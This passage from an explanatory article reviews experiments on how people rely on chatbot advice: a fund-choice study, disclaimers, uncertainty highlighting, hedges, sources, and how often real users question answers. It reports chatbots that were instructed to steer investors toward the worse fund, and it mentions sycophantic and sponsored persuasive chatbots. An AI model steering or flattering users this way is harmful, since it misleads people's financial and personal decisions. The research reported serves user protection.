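A payment of 45 units gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with the first provider and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with the second. A payment of 100 units gives 89.2 with the first and 91.2 with the second. The first provider is better for payments of up to 66 units and the second for anything larger, however the index performs. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund.

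Other investors chatted with an adviser before choosing. For some, this was a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two funds, picked at random. The model identified the better fund in 99% of neutral tests, so its bad advice came from the instructions. Some investors also read that their bank provided the chatbot and would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. Another group chatted with a fellow participant, knowing that this person could earn a bonus from their choice. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund:

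| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Greubel and colleagues expected the disclosure to make investors more sceptical, but it made no significant difference. Their estimate is not precise enough to rule out a benefit of about 9 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Even a benefit of that size would have reversed less than half of the 29-point drop in correct choices that the chatbot caused.

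Investors learned from the disclosure that the bank had an interest, but not which fund paid the bonus. A suspicious investor therefore couldn't tell which way to correct, and doing the opposite of the advice would have meant rejecting the better fund about half the time. The safest response was to do the arithmetic, but choosing the wrong fund cost less than 10 pence on average, so investors had little reason to bother. Someone choosing a pension fund has far more at stake, because a small difference in fees compounds over decades.

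A more explicit disclosure might not have worked either. Greubel and colleagues cite a study by Salvi and colleagues in which persuasive chatbots led more people to select sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce this effect.

The chatbot also influenced investors more than the human advisers did. Most of these advisers were not professionals. A smaller group who worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot but still had less influence. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), the chatbot's conversations scored 6.2 for persuasiveness on a nine-point scale, and the human advisers' scored 4.7. GPT-5 mini gave these ratings and had also written the chatbot's messages, so it may have favoured their style.

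### A preference for human advisers

Preferring human advice may do little to protect people from a chatbot's mistakes. In three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, Kappes and colleagues found that most participants preferred human advice, but AI advice moved their decisions about as much as human advice did.

Musso and Kappes (2023) describe two experiments, with 138 and 578 people. They asked participants which adviser they preferred, then had them play an investment game for money over 32 or 26 rounds, with advice from an AI or a human. Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* presents the preference for humans as a possible obstacle to people using AI advice that would improve their decisions. If the preference has little effect on behaviour, it does little to keep people from using good advice or to protect them from bad advice.

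Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, ran three paid experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. Greubel and colleagues report that people were more likely to follow ChatGPT's recommendations.

Noticing a fault in a chatbot doesn't necessarily reduce trust in it. In the malaria charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants judged ChatGPT to be more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also more trustworthy.

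### Warnings that appear under every answer

A chatbot's standard warning is meant to create doubt in people who don't already have it. Kıyak and colleagues tested one in a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT to work out diagnoses. Only some of the students saw the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The warning did not change how the students took the chatbot's diagnostic advice, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of such research by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026). This may be because medical students probably already know that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

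The review also covers a study by Spearing and colleagues, who tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false claims it had generated. People's general trust in AI fell, but the false claims influenced them about as much as before.

A warning that appears under every answer can't help anyone tell good answers from bad, and neither can the tone of a chatbot that always sounds confident.

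Such a warning can only lower trust in everything the chatbot writes. Lower trust may have helped the students whom Vicente and Matute warned about an AI's error rate, but it could harm people who already reject good advice, as some participants in Bean and colleagues' study did.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and implicit answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers included good and bad advice about equally often and presented it in four ways:

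- **Plain:** The advice gave an answer and an explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** A sentence at the end reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.
- **Highlighting:** Red or pink marked the words about which the model was uncertain.
- **Implicit answer:** The advice gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer.

The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. Following meant switching to the suggested option on the LSAT questions, and moving any distance toward the suggested number on the jars. Advice about the jars counted as good if following it would improve the estimate.

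| Format | LSAT: good advice followed | LSAT: bad advice followed | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

Only the disclaimer made people significantly better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the LSAT questions. This evidence is fragile, because the result only just reached significance and Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons. Each person also saw the disclaimer just a few times, and the researchers expect its effect may fade as people get used to it. The disclaimer told people to verify the answer, which may be more useful than a reminder that mistakes happen.

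Implicit answers had the clearest drawback, since on the jar task they reduced the use of good advice from 91% to 67%, as well as the use of bad advice from 85% to 57%. People had to finish a calculation to find out what the advice recommended, and some apparently didn't think it was worth the effort. None of the three alternatives significantly improved people's final accuracy compared with plain advice.

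Whether extra caution helps users on balance depends on how accurate the chatbot is. On the LSAT questions, highlighting reduced the use of good advice by 14 percentage points and of bad advice by 18. The 14-point drop was not statistically significant, but the following estimates assume both drops are real. If a chatbot disagrees with a user 100 times and is right in 50 cases, highlighting makes the user reject 7 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. If the chatbot is right in 90 cases, the user rejects about 13 more right answers and about 2 more wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer improves the result only if the user's own answer was right.

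People also judged their own decisions poorly. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the better choice.

### Hedges, sources and contradictions

A chatbot can hedge its uncertain answers instead of showing a fixed warning. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment by Kim and others on a search tool that gave wrong answers to medical questions. Some of these answers were hedged, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", or impersonally. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, conclude from research on hedging and highlighting that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately. A hedge works only if people notice it, and Denecke and Gabarron's participants mostly thought the chatbot sounded confident even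 when its wording was tentative.

Sources give people a way to check a chatbot's answers, but people who check them can still miss mistakes. In their first study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. The participants checked its sources on 30 occasions. On many of these, ChatGPT was right, so there was no error to find. In 7 cases, people who checked sources rejected a wrong answer, and in 4 others they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer. Checking therefore failed in about a third of these 11 cases.

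Their second study was a controlled experiment with 308 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither:

| What Theta provided | People agreed when Theta was right | People agreed when Theta was wrong |
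|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only an answer agreed more often with wrong answers than right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which a general warning can't do.

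The benefit was modest, partly because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even those who clicked usually got these questions wrong, although the sources were generally accurate. Sources also made people more confident in their answers, including when Theta was wrong.

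Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so readers could have rejected them without looking anything up. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so the difference may come partly from the questions themselves.

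Checking a chatbot's source gives less protection against inherited bias when the source is not independent of the mistake. If a misconception is common on the web, a chatbot may learn it in pretraining and then find a page that repeats it. A user who checks that page will see the error confirmed.

### How often users question answers

People in an experiment may check a chatbot's answers more than they would at home, because they know they are being studied. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT but also with Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They found 368,644 cases in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it. The user questioned the answer in 28.7% of these cases, by asking for evidence or confirmation or by objecting, and carried on without questioning it in the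 rest.

People could check advice more or less often than this figure suggests. A user who looked something up elsewhere and then continued the conversation counts as accepting the answer. The analysis also leaves out any answer the user didn't reply to, which is often the last one before a person acts. A question such as "Are you sure?" counts as scrutiny, although the user is only asking the same chatbot again, as the Boston Consulting Group employees did when GPT-4 defended its conclusions.

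Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%). People know that technical advice has failed if their computer still doesn't work, but they get no similar sign that a sentence in an essay is slanted.

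Users seldom had a source to inspect in the conversation. A web address appeared in 1.3% of the answers, though the records may have lost some links that users saw on screen. Software flagged about 32% of the answers as appealing to research, experts or another authority, but Biswas and Lin put the share closer to 21% after allowing for the software's mistakes.

Uncertain wording was only weakly associated with scrutiny. Relative to accepting an answer, users were about 10% more likely to check it and 4% more likely to dispute it if it contained such wording. This may be because the wording is so common. It appeared in 62% of Grok's answers, so it wouldn't help users identify doubtful answers much better than a warning under every answer would.

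### What a specific warning would need

A useful warning has to appear on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and puts a warning on 8 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. Then 8 of the 17 answers with a warning are wrong (47%), compared with 2 of the 83 without one (about 2%). A user who checked only the 17 could find 8 of the 10 errors with about a sixth of the work of checking every answer.

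Some evidence suggests that specific warnings help. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, people noticed more errors in three kinds of task after reading descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. Blanchard and colleagues, who review the study, call such warnings promising but add that the evidence is limited. None of the studies they reviewed varied the subject of the advice to test whether people check more carefully where errors are more likely.

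Whoever writes a warning must first know where the errors are, which is a particular problem with bias inherited from training data. Bo and colleagues tested a method that highlights words to which the model gave a low probability. It might catch a guess at an obscure date. But a stereotype or popular misconception can be the most probable continuation because it is common in the training data, so the highlighting may miss it.

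Biased salary advice is even harder to label, because only an audit like Born and colleagues' reveals it. After such an audit, the developer could tell users that the chatbot recommends lower salaries to women for the same job, say by how much, and suggest comparing the figure with published pay data. The size and direction matter because a woman who knows only that the advice may be biased can't tell whether to ask for more or less. In the fund experiment, an equivalent disclosure would have named the fund that paid the bank's bonus.

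A specific warning can also do harm if it is wrong about a particular answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people became more resistant to a chatbot's accurate corrections when told that it favoured the opposing party.

Users would also need an easy way to check, and a reason to use it. When Liao and Sundar's checking tool was optional, only half of the people used it. Ordinary users also rarely get the payment and feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject errors.

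Herweg, one of the researchers behind the fund experiment, argues that transparency about the use of AI is not enough. In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Herweg calls for rules requiring providers to keep AI advice in line with customers' interests, with monitoring and audits to check compliance. People who can compare thousands of answers would then do much of the checking that now falls to users, who see one at a time.

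Companies may still be responsible for what their chatbots say, even if they leave users to check it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.
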